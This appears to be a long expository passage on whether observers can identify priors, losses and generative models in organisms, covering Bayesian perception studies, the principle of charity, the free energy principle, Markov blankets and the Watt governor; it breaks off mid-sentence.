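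The experimenter then dims the lights until σ² equals σ₀². The first person now relies more on her expectations and points at 5 degrees, but the second still points at 8.

Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, tested this idea in simulation. With 90 simulated trials at one level of visual uncertainty, the prior and the cost of effort were hard to separate, but 45 trials at each of two levels gave good estimates of both. They also fitted their models to data from people who threw bean bags, slid a virtual puck or pushed with a given force. For one person in the force task, the estimated average of the prior depended heavily on which loss function they assumed. They did not test the two-level design on people.

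Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, provide a general theory for tasks in which people estimate a single quantity, such as the angle of a line. They assume that the loss is the size of the error raised to some power *p*. With *p* = 2, for example, an error twice as large is four times as costly. They find that the precision of the senses is identifiable from responses at one low level of noise, but the prior and *p* usually aren't. If one prior fits with power *p*₁, another fits equally well with power *p*₂:

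prior₂ ∝ prior₁ × J^((*p*₂ − *p*₁)/4).

Here J is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the senses register each angle. It is four times as high where people can detect differences half as large. Suppose J is four times as high for vertical lines as for slanted ones. Then someone who expects all angles equally and has *p* = 2 will respond just like someone who expects vertical lines four times as often as slanted ones and has *p* = 6.

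Two low levels of noise are enough to identify the senses' precision, the prior and *p* in nearly all cases, even if the experimenter doesn't know how large the noise is. A model chosen at random would almost certainly not be an exception, but the exceptions include a common model of how people judge time intervals. In this model, errors grow in proportion to the quantity being judged (Weber's law) and the prior is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Testing more noise levels won't separate its prior from *p*. Hahn and colleagues suggest first getting people used to a different distribution of intervals, which worked in a simulation. Straub and colleagues had used the same model, but they could still separate the prior from the cost of effort because they assumed that *p* was 2.

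Hahn and colleagues also applied their theory to an earlier experiment by de Gardelle and colleagues. People saw striped patches for 20, 40, 80, 160 or 1,000 milliseconds and reproduced their angle, over 9,936 trials. With 2,000 trials from a single exposure time, the best and worst values of *p* usually differed by less than 5 in log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the data. With 2,000 trials split between two very different exposure times, the gap could exceed 20. The full data favoured a high power, such as *p* = 8, and a nearly uniform prior, which matched the angles people saw in the experiment. Their vision was more precise for vertical and horizontal lines, which are also more common in everyday scenes. By the formula above, a researcher who assumed the usual *p* = 2 and used one exposure time would have wrongly inferred that people expected slanted lines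 more often than vertical or horizontal ones.

These results assume that people are Bayesian observers, and that a longer exposure makes their senses more precise without changing the prior or the loss. They also assume that an error of a given size costs the same at every angle, which is Savage's assumption again. An observer of this kind chooses the answer that minimises

Σ prior × likelihood × loss,

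summed over the possible angles. If errors about vertical lines were four times as costly, that would have exactly the same effect as a prior that made vertical lines four times as probable, at every exposure time. Changing the noise can separate the prior from a dislike of effort or of large errors, but not from caring more about some states of the world than others. To separate those, an experimenter would have to change the stakes, as the friend did by paying for Ben's taxi. Active inference, a theory of perception and action, makes the exchange part of its notation by writing preferences as priors.

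### Charity

Philosophers have a different way to choose among the combinations. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language. What people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, so the interpreter can't work out either without assuming something about the other. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that the speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about the world. If a friend who can clearly see a passing ketch calls it a "yawl", it is probably better to conclude that he uses the word differently from us, rather than that he has misjudged the position of its mast.

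In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asked how to work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. His principle of charity requires Karl to believe and want roughly what we would have if we had lived his life and had his evidence, so Karl need not agree with us. A separate principle requires these beliefs and desires to make sense of what he does. Together, the principles rule out the interpretation that the rat hates food and plans badly. They can also distinguish Anna from Ben. If the forecast Ben saw gave rain a probability of 0.5, and he has no coat and a long way to go, we should credit him with Ben's beliefs and needs rather than Anna's.

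Lewis's interpreter looks at what the agent has seen and been through as well as what it chooses. The interpreter also assumes that the agent learns from evidence much as we do and that similar needs lead to similar desires. Davidson thought assumptions like these couldn't turn out false, because if we couldn't find a creature mostly right and mostly consistent, we would have no reason to say it had beliefs at all. A realist about representation can't accept that, because realism allows a creature to have many false beliefs whether or not anyone could interpret it.

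Charity is easiest to justify when we interpret other people, because their bodies, senses and upbringing resemble ours. It is harder to justify for a tick, since we know much less about what we would want if we had lived its life. Even with people, charity can hide mistakes. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may overestimate his chances, or he may know the odds and enjoy hoping to win. The second explanation is more charitable, but a psychologist who always chose the charitable explanation would never discover that people misjudge small probabilities.

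## How does the free energy principle attribute a model of the niche to an organism?

Savage's theorem and Lewis's interpreter both start from an agent that makes choices. The free energy principle starts from the more basic fact that every living organism stays within the range of states in which it can survive. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask what things must do if they exist, rather than what things must do in order to exist, which they say is the question many biological theories address. They argue that anything that keeps a boundary and persists will look as if it is inferring the causes of its sensations under a generative model. Those causes lie in the organism's niche, so proponents conclude that the organism models its niche.

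### Variational free energy

Suppose we have a generative model p(η, s) of a hidden cause η and a sensation s. The surprise of the sensation is −ln p(s), which is high if the model makes the sensation improbable. To calculate p(s), one has to add up the probabilities of every cause that could have produced s, and there are usually far too many. Variational free energy avoids this by using a belief q(η), a probability distribution over causes that need not be correct:

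F = E_q[ln q(η) − ln p(η, s)].

Here E_q means the average over causes, weighted by the belief. Since p(η, s) = p(η | s) × p(s), we can split this into two terms:

F = E_q[ln q(η) − ln p(η | s)] − ln p(s).

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief is from the true posterior p(η | s). The second is the surprise. The divergence is zero if the belief and the posterior are the same and positive otherwise, so free energy is never smaller than surprise.

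For example, suppose sun and cloud are equally likely outside a lizard's burrow, and the entrance feels warm with probability 0.8 in sun and 0.2 under cloud. Warmth then has a probability of 0.5 and a surprise of 0.69, and the posterior probability of sun is 0.8. If the lizard feels warmth but still gives sun a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 0.22 and the free energy is about 0.92. If it changes its belief to 0.8, the divergence falls to zero and the free energy falls to 0.69.

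Free energy also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the belief from the prior, and accuracy is the log probability of the sensation, averaged over the belief. For the lizard's corrected belief, these are 0.19 and −0.50, so free energy is again 0.69. A belief with low free energy therefore explains the sensation without departing from the prior more than it has to.

An organism could reduce its free energy without calculating any probabilities. Say the lizard's skin senses 24 degrees, but it expects 20. The prior and the sensory noise both have a variance of 1, and an internal state μ is the mean of the lizard's belief about the true temperature. If the belief has the correct variance, which is ½, then apart from a constant

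F(μ) = ½(24 − μ)² + ½(μ − 20)².

If μ changes at a rate proportional to the downward slope of F, then

dμ/dt ∝ (24 − μ) + (20 − μ) = 44 − 2μ.

This is positive below 22 and negative above it, so μ settles at 22 wherever it starts.

We can also write F as (μ − 22)² + 4. The first term is the divergence, which falls to zero when μ is 22. The 4 is the surprise of sensing 24 degrees when expecting 20. The lizard can't reduce this surprise by changing its belief, but it can by moving into the shade until its skin senses 20. In active inference, perception and action both reduce F, and the expected 20 degrees also serves as the temperature the lizard prefers.

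Even someone who could read μ couldn't identify the model from one reading, because μ would also settle at 22 if the lizard expected 21 degrees with a prior variance of ½.

### From a boundary to a belief

We simply assumed that this lizard had a generative model. The general argument tries to derive one from the lizard's persistence.

The first step is to define a system's boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside and outside of the system statistically independent. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) uses a bacillus as an example. The bacillus's membrane supplies the sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and its protein filaments supply the active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

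The next assumption is that the system is in a steady state. It keeps returning to the same characteristic states, so the probability of finding it in each one stays the same. The average motion of such a system has two parts. One moves it towards more probable states and offsets random disturbances, while the other circulates it among equally probable states. More probable states have lower surprise, so the first part reduces surprise. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) describes this sort of mechanics as formalising the truism that on average systems do what they do on average.

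A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly doesn't seem to have one steady state. Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020) reply in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* that the set of characteristic states can change slowly over an organism's life.

The third step connects internal states to external ones. Suppose the level of some enzyme in the lizard varies with the temperature of its skin, and that a biologist who measures everything over a long period finds these averages, all relative to normal:

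| Skin temperature | Average air temperature | Average enzyme level |
|---|---|---|
| 4° below | 2° below | 6 units below |
| normal | normal | normal |
| 4° above | 2° above | 6 units above |

She can now translate enzyme levels into air temperatures by dividing by three. In general, if the variables follow a joint bell curve and there is one of each kind, she multiplies the enzyme level by

covariance of air and skin / covariance of enzyme and skin.

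Da Costa and colleagues then assign each internal state a belief about the outside. This belief has the translated value as its mean and the same variance as the true posterior. An enzyme level 6 units above normal therefore encodes the belief that the air is probably about 2 degrees warmer than normal.

The translation works only if any two blanket states with the same average internal state also have the same average external state. The translation would fail if the enzyme level stayed the same on average at every skin temperature. But it almost certainly works if there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables and the links between them have randomly chosen strengths.

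The last step is to describe the internal dynamics as inference. For any skin temperature, the average enzyme level encodes the true posterior exactly, so the divergence is zero and free energy is as low as the internal state can make it. In one simulation by Da Costa and colleagues, average free energy fell steadily after an improbable event at the boundary, though the circulating part of the motion can make it rise temporarily.

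The lizard's free energy fell as μ approached 22 because its belief was approaching the posterior. In the general argument, by contrast, Friston and colleagues define the belief as equal to the posterior, so the divergence is always zero and only the surprise can change. They ask whether calling this process inference is just "teleological window-dressing". They answer that the most likely paths of the internal and active states are also those of a Bayesian filter, an engineering method that uses noisy data to track something hidden. If so, an engineer could simulate the organism as a filter, but people still dispute whether this makes the inference real.

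They also point out that the argument still works if we swap the labels "internal" and "external", so anyone who uses it to attribute beliefs about the burrow to the lizard must also attribute beliefs about the lizard to the burrow.

### Does the derivation work?

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found serious gaps in earlier versions of the argument. Some papers had defined a Markov blanket by which states directly influence which, and others by statistical independence at the steady state. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that meet each definition without meeting the other. They also gave a counterexample to the original "free energy lemma", which was meant to show that internal states move as if reducing free energy. They concluded that the Bayesian interpretation was not sufficiently justified, but did not claim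 that the argument was beyond repair. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) also discusses criticisms of the blanket condition, the lemma and the assumptions about circulating motion.

The version by Da Costa and colleagues avoids some of these problems by directly assuming the blanket's statistical independence, along with a steady state that follows a bell curve. But this independence is a strong assumption for an animal with a memory. It means that once we know what the animal is sensing and doing now, we can learn nothing more about the world outside from its internal states. Two desert ants on the same bare salt pan may be sensing and doing exactly the same things, yet we could still work out where each ant's nest is from the running total in its head.

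Friston and colleagues also apply the argument to whole paths through time, which handles the ant better. Once we know where the ant began and everything it has sensed and done since, its running total adds no information. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) notes that a blanket over paths often entails a blanket over states. The conjecture that this holds for complicated enough systems has been only partly demonstrated. The ant seems to be an exception, with a blanket over paths but not over states.

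Raja and colleagues object that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that a blanket becomes almost certain to exist as a system gains variables. However, the result it relies on concerns "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. If a blanket is only approximate, we should expect the beliefs to be approximate too.

### Where is the generative model?

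Friston and colleagues treat the steady-state density, the probability of each combination of external, blanket and internal states, as the generative model. For the lizard, this is the distribution behind the biologist's table, which describes the lizard and its surroundings together over a long period.

This helps to explain the claim by Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, that states of the brain do not encode the generative model. The internal states encode the recognition density, which is the organism's current belief about its surroundings. The lizard's enzyme level encodes the belief that the air is warm today, but nothing in the lizard has to list how often each combination of air, skin and enzyme occurs. In their terms, the organism embodies the recognition density but only "entails" the generative model, or enacts it through adaptive behaviour.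 Their opponents hold that the generative model is a structure in the brain that works like a map.

But Ramstead and colleagues also say that the generative model guides what the organism does. If so, a lizard that expects 20 degrees must differ internally from one that expects 25. The difference could be in how strongly one nerve acts on another, rather than in a stored number. It is plausible that the brain contains no separate copy of the generative model, but much less plausible that the model could guide action if nothing in the organism depended on it.

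### An organism as a model of its niche

*Self-organization, free energy minimization, and optimal grip on a field of affordances* (Bruineberg and Rietveld, 2014) quotes a stronger claim from Friston's early work, that an agent "does not *have* a model of its world—it *is* a model". In practice, this means that "every aspect of our brain can be predicted from our environment". *First-Order Embodiment, Second-Order Embodiment, Third-Order Embodiment* explains the idea with the example of a fish, which has to live in water because its body incorporates the laws of its surroundings.

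Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) extend this to evolution in *The Markov blankets of life*. They treat natural selection as a form of Bayesian model selection, in which lineages that fit their surroundings survive much as hypotheses that fit the data gain probability. In their account, an organism becomes a model of its environment over time, which they consider consistent with the good regulator theorem. *The Active Inference Approach to Ecological Perception* likewise treats the whole body as a generative model of the niche, so even a plant counts as a model. It treats the brain as a later addition that handles more complicated cases.

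Bruineberg and Rietveld don't fully accept that the niche implies the structure of the organism, and they are right to be cautious. A biologist could learn something about the air from a bat's wing or a bird's, but nobody could infer the structure of either wing from the air.

A biologist may also learn things from an organism's body that are of no use to the organism. *Morphological Computation* objects that Friston's proposal conflates information available to an observer with information available to the system. A fish's shape reveals a good deal about water, but the fish can't consult its shape to predict a current. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* (Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, 2020) accepts a similar point from the philosopher William Ramsey, that skin darkens in the sun without representing the sun.

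The niche also comes to fit the organism, because organisms reshape their surroundings. *A World Unto Itself* (Vasil, Badcock and colleagues, 2020) describes this process, which biologists call niche construction. For example, a beaver that dams a stream creates a pond that suits beavers. A close match between an animal and its niche therefore doesn't show that the animal or its ancestors learned beforehand what the place was like.

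### Same niche, same model?

If a niche shapes the model, two organisms in the same niche should have similar models. In Friston, in *The Physics of 'As If'*, this appears almost as an aside. He writes that all models are parts of his own generative model, "and possibly yours, if you are sufficiently like me". Spelled out, the argument would be:

1. Two organisms share a niche and a way of life.
2. So they keep returning to similar states, which means that they have similar steady states.
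3. The steady state supplies the generative model, so they have similar generative models.

The step from 1 to 2 is doubtful because the steady state includes what the organism senses and what goes on inside it. Bats and swifts both catch insects in flight, but a bat can find them by echolocation and a swift finds them by sight. Their sensory states differ, and may also differ in what they reveal about where an insect is.

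Two animals that sense exactly the same things can still differ inside. A second lizard might lack this enzyme but have a hormone that falls by 2 units when its skin is 4 degrees warmer than normal. The biologist would translate this fall into air 2 degrees warmer than normal, so she would attribute the same belief to both lizards. She would attribute it to any lizard whose internal states allow a translation, because the belief is just the posterior for the air given the skin, which she can calculate from the air and the skin alone. The lizards differ in their generative models if those models cover internal states, but share one that covers only causes and sensations, from which she can't learn how they work.

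A shared steady state wouldn't establish a shared world model either. Suppose two foxes each spend a third of their time at a den, a stream and a wood. One always goes from the den to the stream to the wood and back to the den, and the other goes the opposite way. Observations at random times would give the same statistics for both foxes, even though the stream comes right after the den for one and right before it for the other. Da Costa and colleagues allow for this, since their steady state doesn't determine the circulating part of the motion. The version of the argument based on paths would distinguish the foxes, but then similar steady states wouldn't be enough to establish similar models.

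Much therefore depends on what "sufficiently like me" means. If it includes being alike inside, the conclusion follows, but we would already have to know that the organisms were. If it means only having a similar niche and behaviour, the conclusion doesn't follow. For two people the argument seems convincing mainly because they also share ancestors and anatomy, and that evidence doesn't depend on the free energy principle.

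Vasil and colleagues use similarity differently. They propose that people have evolved a prior belief that "we are the same kind of creature, inhabiting the same kind of niche", and that they communicate to gather evidence for it. People could hold this belief even if it were false. Vasil and colleagues also call communication a self-fulfilling prophecy, so some of the similarity people find may come from talking to one another. *Active Inference and Cooperative Communication* proposes an ecological alternative to Vasil and colleagues' assumption that communication serves to align mental states.

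### What an observer would have to measure

The biologist needed to record air, skin and enzyme together, whereas a behavioural record contains only blanket states. If she added the weather to that record, she could calculate the belief that the translation would assign, but she still wouldn't know whether any internal state encodes it.

Suppose two lizards both move into the shade when their skin gets hot. In one, the heat raises the level of an enzyme that acts on the muscles. In the other, the skin acts on the muscles directly, and the internal states have the same average at every skin temperature. The free energy principle allows both arrangements, because active states may respond directly to sensory states. The lizards could behave identically, but the principle's translation of internal states into beliefs about the niche works only for the first. Telling them apart would require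 sampling their internal states at different skin temperatures.

Researchers who fit active inference models to choices don't take such measurements. They assume that the agent has a generative model and chooses its actions by a related quantity, expected free energy. Biehl and colleagues say that their objections don't affect this approach, because it assumes the kind of agent that the derivation was meant to produce.

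## Does the model belong to the organism or to the observer's description?

The biologist who translated a lizard's enzyme levels into beliefs about the air used her measurements to calculate a generative model of the lizard and its burrow. Realists say that the lizard's brain also contains a generative model, enactive philosophers say that the lizard enacts one by behaving as it does, and instrumentalists say that the only model is the biologist's.

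### Brains, behaviour and notebooks

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy is a prominent realist. As Ramstead and colleagues summarise his work with Alex Kiefer, the brain corrects its prediction errors until reliable channels run both ways between the neurons that receive sensory input and those that represent its causes. The upward channel infers causes from sensations, while the downward channel, which is the generative model, predicts sensations from causes. On this account, the generative model would be a physical part of the brain that an injury could damage.

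Paweł Gładziejewski, another realist, compares the generative model to a map. On his account, a rat's stored layout works as a map if its parts are related to each other in the same way as the parts of the maze, and if the rat finds food because of this likeness. The rat must also be able to use the layout when it isn't in the maze, and to detect its own errors.

Ramstead and colleagues, who defend the enactive reading, argue that the mathematics of active inference doesn't require such a map in the brain. They add in a footnote that a description in terms of free energy may or may not involve an explicit generative model. Their argument is a good reason not to infer a map from the mathematics, but it isn't evidence that brains lack one.

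Among instrumentalists, Thomas van Es argued in 2020 that the models in this literature belong to the scientists. Mel Andrews argued in 2021 that the free energy principle is a mathematical structure to which scientists add an interpretation. On that view, it is a mistake to ask whether the principle itself is true of lizards, though one can ask whether a particular model built with it is.

Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2021) are hard to place. In *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, they describe the generative model as "just an interpretation" of the steady-state density, and say that we can read the hidden states as "explanatory fictions". This sounds instrumentalist, but in their account the organism itself entertains the fictions. They also say that a creature must contain some structures that hold its knowledge in a form that can guide action.

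### The governor as an agent

The Watt governor is a useful test case because we know how it works. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used it to argue that a system can regulate something well without representing anything. A computer doing the same job would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed and calculate how far to move the throttle valve. The governor does none of this, because its spinning weights are simply linked to the valve.

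Van Gelder accepted that the angle of the arms is related to the engine's speed, but said that correlation alone doesn't make one thing represent another. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) reports William Bechtel's reply that this is more than a correlation, since the valve uses the arm angle as an indicator of speed. This is a fair point, because if someone held the arms out by hand, the valve would close as though the engine were racing. But the arms indicate only how fast the engine is running at about that moment. Nothing in the governor predicts how fast the engine would run with the valve further open, so even if Bechtel is right, the governor doesn't contain a world model.

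Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed that the governor nevertheless fits the equations of active inference. They give it a generative model of what it "senses", the arm angle ψ:

ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

Here x is the hidden state behind the measurement, and x′ is its rate of change. The terms z and w are noise, and ψ₀ is the angle at which the arms settle under the current load. The number α determines how quickly the hidden state should return to ψ₀.

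Free energy then consists mainly of two squared errors, one about the angle and one about how the hidden state changes. Each is multiplied by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the noise. Baltieri and colleagues assume that α is very large. The governor's estimate of x then goes to ψ₀ almost at once and stays there, so it behaves as if it were sure that its arms belonged at ψ₀ whatever it sensed. It can reduce the remaining error only by acting, and its action changes at the rate

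−*k* × *c* × π × (ψ − ψ₀),

where *k* is a learning rate, *c* is the effect of action on the angle, and π is the precision of its senses. Ordinary mechanics gives the rate at which the engine's speed changes near equilibrium:

−sin ψ₀ × (*K*/*I*) × (ψ − ψ₀).

*K* relates the height of the arms to the engine's torque, and *I* is the flywheel's moment of inertia, its resistance to changes in speed. The two expressions are the same if *k* = 1, *c* = sin ψ₀ and π = *K*/*I*. For example, if sin ψ₀ is 0.5, *K*/*I* is 2 and the arms are 0.1 radians too high, both expressions give −0.1.

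The match requires a strange reading of the parts. The precision of the governor's senses depends on the engine's flywheel, so fitting a heavier flywheel would lower that precision even if the governor were unchanged. Baltieri and colleagues also point out that we could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They derive only the equation for the engine's speed and take the equations for the swinging arms from mechanics.

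If a governor has no beliefs, this example proves that a system can fit an active inference model without having any. It doesn't rule out beliefs in other systems that fit such a model. Similarly, a parrot may say "good morning" without understanding it, but we can't infer from this that its owner doesn't understand the words either.

Baltieri and colleagues say that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be a category mistake, because the noise terms and the large α express an observer's uncertainty and assumptions. They are right about the governor, which has no separate part that holds the estimate of x. But they also call it misleading to treat generative models as internal to any system, and suggest that people who do so are mistaking a scientist's tools for objects in the world. The governor example doesn't support such a general claim. A brain might have one group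 of cells whose activity follows an estimate and another whose activity follows the error, and experiments can test whether it does.

### Is the description useful?

Anthony Chemero suggested the more practical question of whether we understand the governor better by saying that its arm angle represents speed. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) argues that we do, and that the governor really is computing. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues that active inference doesn't help us in this way. He asks what a thermostat will do if its spring sticks, or if the heater can come on only once an hour. This is easy to answer if we think of the thermostat as a feedback system, but if we think of it as predicting a constant temperature, we probably have to derive new equations first.

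A commenter objected that one could make similar complaints about Hamiltonian mechanics, a reformulation of Newton's laws that also applies to everything. Byrnes replied that physicists who tried to avoid Hamiltonian mechanics would keep rediscovering it, but he had not yet seen a claim about how the brain works that is easier to explain with the free energy principle. Baltieri and colleagues see some use for active inference as a common language that connects the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle with work in psychology and physics. Such a language can be useful to researchers even if the governor itself has no model.

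In *Modelling ourselves*, Pezzulo and Sims (2021) try to reconcile the two sides by arguing that people disagree about whether the free energy principle involves representations because they mean different things by the word. Some only require an inner variable that is separate from what it stands for. Others also require it to have a similar structure to that thing, to be capable of being correct or incorrect, or to be available when the thing is absent. For instance, our visual system processes what an object is and where it is in two partly separate streams. This matches the world, where the same object can turn up in different places, so the anatomy is a model of that fact in the structural sense, but it doesn't follow that anyone can consult it. The different definitions explain much of the dispute, but whether a rat can use a maze's layout while away from the maze doesn't depend on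 what we call a representation.

Constant, Clark and Friston (2021), in *Representation Wars*, count a process as representational if it is about something else and can succeed or fail in matching it. They argue that a brain that works by active inference can have both representational and non-representational processes. Planning, for example, is representational because the brain uses beliefs about future states to compare courses of action. But they assume that active inference is a suitable theory of the brain. The governor's equations also contain an estimate of a hidden state, which can be right or wrong. So we can use these conditions to identify representational processes only if we already know that the system carries out the equations, and realists and instrumentalists disagree about whether it does.

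### One motion, many models

Even if a lizard does contain an estimate of the temperature, its movements may not determine the rest of its generative model. Take the lizard that senses 24 degrees and expects 20, and let σ² be the variance of its sensory noise and τ² the variance of its prior. Its estimate μ changes at the rate

κ × [(24 − μ)/σ² + (20 − μ)/τ²],

where κ is a rate constant. With both variances at 1, μ settled at 22. If we quadruple both, it still settles at

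(24/4 + 20/4) / (1/4 + 1/4) = 11/0.5 = 22.

The estimate now moves a quarter as fast, but quadrupling κ restores its speed. The same holds for any skin temperature, so two biologists could agree about every movement of μ and still disagree about how sure the lizard is. One would say its belief has a variance of ½, and the other would say 2. The governor has the same ambiguity, because a precision of 1 and a learning rate of 2 give the same action as a precision of 2 and a learning rate of 1.

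A realist might reply that this is only a difference in units, like that between Celsius and Fahrenheit. That would be true if the lizard used its confidence only to weigh its senses against its prior. But suppose it can also put its head out of the burrow to check the temperature, at some risk from hawks. A lizard with a variance of 2 has more to gain from checking than one with a variance of ½. If the lizard uses the same stored confidence to decide whether to check, there is a fact about how sure it is, which μ alone doesn't reveal.

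### An exact "as if"

Friston often writes that the brain behaves "as if" it were inferring the causes of its sensations. In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Michael Kirchhoff argues that scientists can describe the brain this way only by idealising it. Friston responds with the joke about a physicist whose plan for raising milk production works only for spherical cows in a vacuum. He asks whether generative models are spherical cows and answers "yes and no".

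Friston uses the moon as an example. An astronomer who wants to know its path can treat it as a sphere with a position and a velocity, but someone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. Friston says that the sphere is an exact description at the astronomer's scale. Likewise, he thinks that the activity of large groups of neurons can be described exactly as inference, even if the description doesn't fit single cells. He uses "as if" to mean that the equations for the activity and the equations for inference are mathematically equivalent.

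The moon is a slightly awkward example, because its uneven shape has a tiny effect on its orbit. An exact equivalence for the brain would show that the description is accurate, but not whether the brain contains a generative model. The governor's equation also matches the linearised engine exactly once Baltieri and colleagues have chosen the constants. Friston himself says that a mathematical equivalence is open to several interpretations, and he uses "model" only for a probability distribution over causes and sensations. In that sense, a brain may entail a model without having a part that a neuroscientist could identify as the model.

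### Whose boundary is the Markov blanket?

The same dispute arises over the boundary of the organism. Suppose the biologist records sunshine, air temperature, skin temperature and enzyme level, each of which directly affects only the next. Once she knows the skin temperature, knowing the air temperature and sunshine doesn't help her predict the enzyme level, so skin temperature is the enzyme's Markov blanket. If she loses her skin thermometer and leaves that variable out, air temperature becomes the blanket, although nothing about the lizard has changed.

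In 2022 Jelle Bruineberg and three colleagues, including Baltieri, argued that writers on the free energy principle had confused two ideas. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are sets of variables in a scientist's statistical model, which change when the scientist changes the model. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues accepted the statistical tool but objected to using it to conclude where a mind ends, because the mathematics doesn't establish that a feature of a model is a boundary in nature. Anyone who claims that it is must make further assumptions about the world and defend them.

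Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Multiscale integration*, hold the kind of view the charge is aimed at. They describe their claims about boundaries as ontological, and say that blankets result from a system's own dynamics. On their account, cells, organs, whole organisms, and organisms together with their niches all have blankets. They also say that which boundary matters most depends on what a researcher wants to explain. That is consistent with realism, since a country and its provinces can all have real borders even if a traveller cares about only one. But losing a thermometer is different, because the biologist didn't choose between two existing boundaries.

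Julian Kiverstein and Kirchhoff replied that Bruineberg and colleagues had set the wrong standard for realism. A blanket in a model can represent a real boundary without the organism literally having one, much as a frictionless plane in a physics problem can represent a real slope. This seems right, but it leaves open what makes the representation good. A physicist can measure the slope's friction to see how far off the idealisation is. The biologist can similarly hold the lizard's skin at a constant temperature and warm the air. If the enzyme level still rises, the skin is not the whole boundary.

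In their paper on the "map-territory fallacy fallacy", Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston argued instead that the free energy principle is openly a scientist's model of systems that look as if they are modelling their surroundings. Someone who uses it need not be confusing the map with the territory. This is a good defence of careful users, and instrumentalists could accept all of it, but it doesn't support inferring from a Markov blanket where the mind ends.

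### Which systems meet the conditions?

The biologist's experiment tests only for direct influence, which is not the same condition as statistical independence. One later version of the principle assumed that there is no direct influence between inside and outside, and also put strict limits on the circulating part of the motion. Biehl and colleagues showed that the four kinds of state then form a chain:

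external – sensory – active – internal.

In such a lizard, warmth on the skin could reach the brain only through the muscles, and the muscles could affect the burrow only through the skin. The words "sensory" and "active" are then of doubtful accuracy.

Biehl and colleagues also found a gap in the original argument that internal states encode correct beliefs. That argument tried to show that changing the internal states would not bring the belief any closer to the true posterior, and concluded that the two must be equal. But if a belief about temperature were always ten degrees too high, its difference from the posterior would be the same in every internal state, so no change could reduce it. Biehl and colleagues gave an example in which the difference can be arbitrarily large.

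Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in 2021 that these observations concerned an early formulation. Biehl and colleagues agree that their technical critique does not apply to newer versions, because those assign beliefs to the most likely internal state for each state of the blanket. They regard this as a different principle with its own problem. Suppose the enzyme is most likely to be 6 units above normal when the skin is 4 degrees too warm. If the skin is that warm today but the enzyme is only 3 units above normal, the newer versions still assign the belief that goes with 6 units. Someone who knows the skin temperature can work out that belief without looking at the enzyme, so it is unclear why we should say that the enzyme encodes it.

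This is a more serious problem for realists than the gaps in the proof. Adding assumptions may close those gaps, but a realist wants the lizard's actual internal state to make a difference to what it believes.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined linear systems, which are among the simplest systems the principle might cover. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, reports their conclusion that the usual version of the principle, which uses probabilities of states, explains little about the motion of many physical systems. Aguilera and colleagues also found an ambiguity in what proponents mean by the motion of a system's most probable state. If a lizard's skin warms by 2 degrees in a minute, the most probable enzyme level might rise by 3 units, while an actual enzyme level that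 starts at the most probable value may rise more slowly or not at all. Someone who treats these two changes as the same can conclude that the lizard has updated its belief when only the biologist's calculation has changed.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that there was an ambiguity, but say that the critics misinterpret how surprise and free energy are related, especially where each is lowest and how steeply each changes. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), another comment on the critique, deals with the link between blankets and sparse coupling, in which each part of a system directly affects only some of the others. Sakthivadivel, who defends the principle, considers the critics' derivations largely correct but not fatal to it. He concedes that the version based on states is unsuitable for certain simple systems, and conjectures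 that a version based on whole paths would apply much more widely. If the conjecture fails, proponents can't infer that an organism fits the principle just because it persists, and will have to check each kind of organism.

### What a realist could predict

Byrnes calls the free energy principle an unfalsifiable tautology, and says some of its proponents agree. A lizard may still fail to meet the principle's conditions, just as a triangle drawn on a globe fails to meet those of Pythagoras's theorem. Byrnes believes that the human cortex makes explicit predictions and learns from its errors, but he contrasts this claim with the principle because it could turn out to be false. Realism is testable if it makes claims that could be false in this way, about internal variables that a rival account of the same behaviour doesn't include.

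Two lizards could both walk towards the shade faster the further their skin is above 20 degrees. In the first, the skin's sensors drive the muscles directly. In the second, some cells carry the estimate μ, and the difference between skin temperature and μ drives the muscles. At 24 degrees μ settles at 22, so the difference is 2. With the right strength of connection, both lizards walk at the same speed once μ has settled. But if an experimenter stimulates the second lizard's cells until μ is 23, the difference halves and the lizard should slow to half its speed until μ drifts back to 22. A realist about the second lizard's model predicts that such cells exist, a prediction that someone who thinks it has only a reflex does not make.

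Finding the cells wouldn't be enough, because an engineer could describe μ as a running average with a pull towards 20. The Bayesian account also predicts how the weights should change. If the lizard's sensors become noisier, so that their variance rises from 1 to 4, μ should settle at

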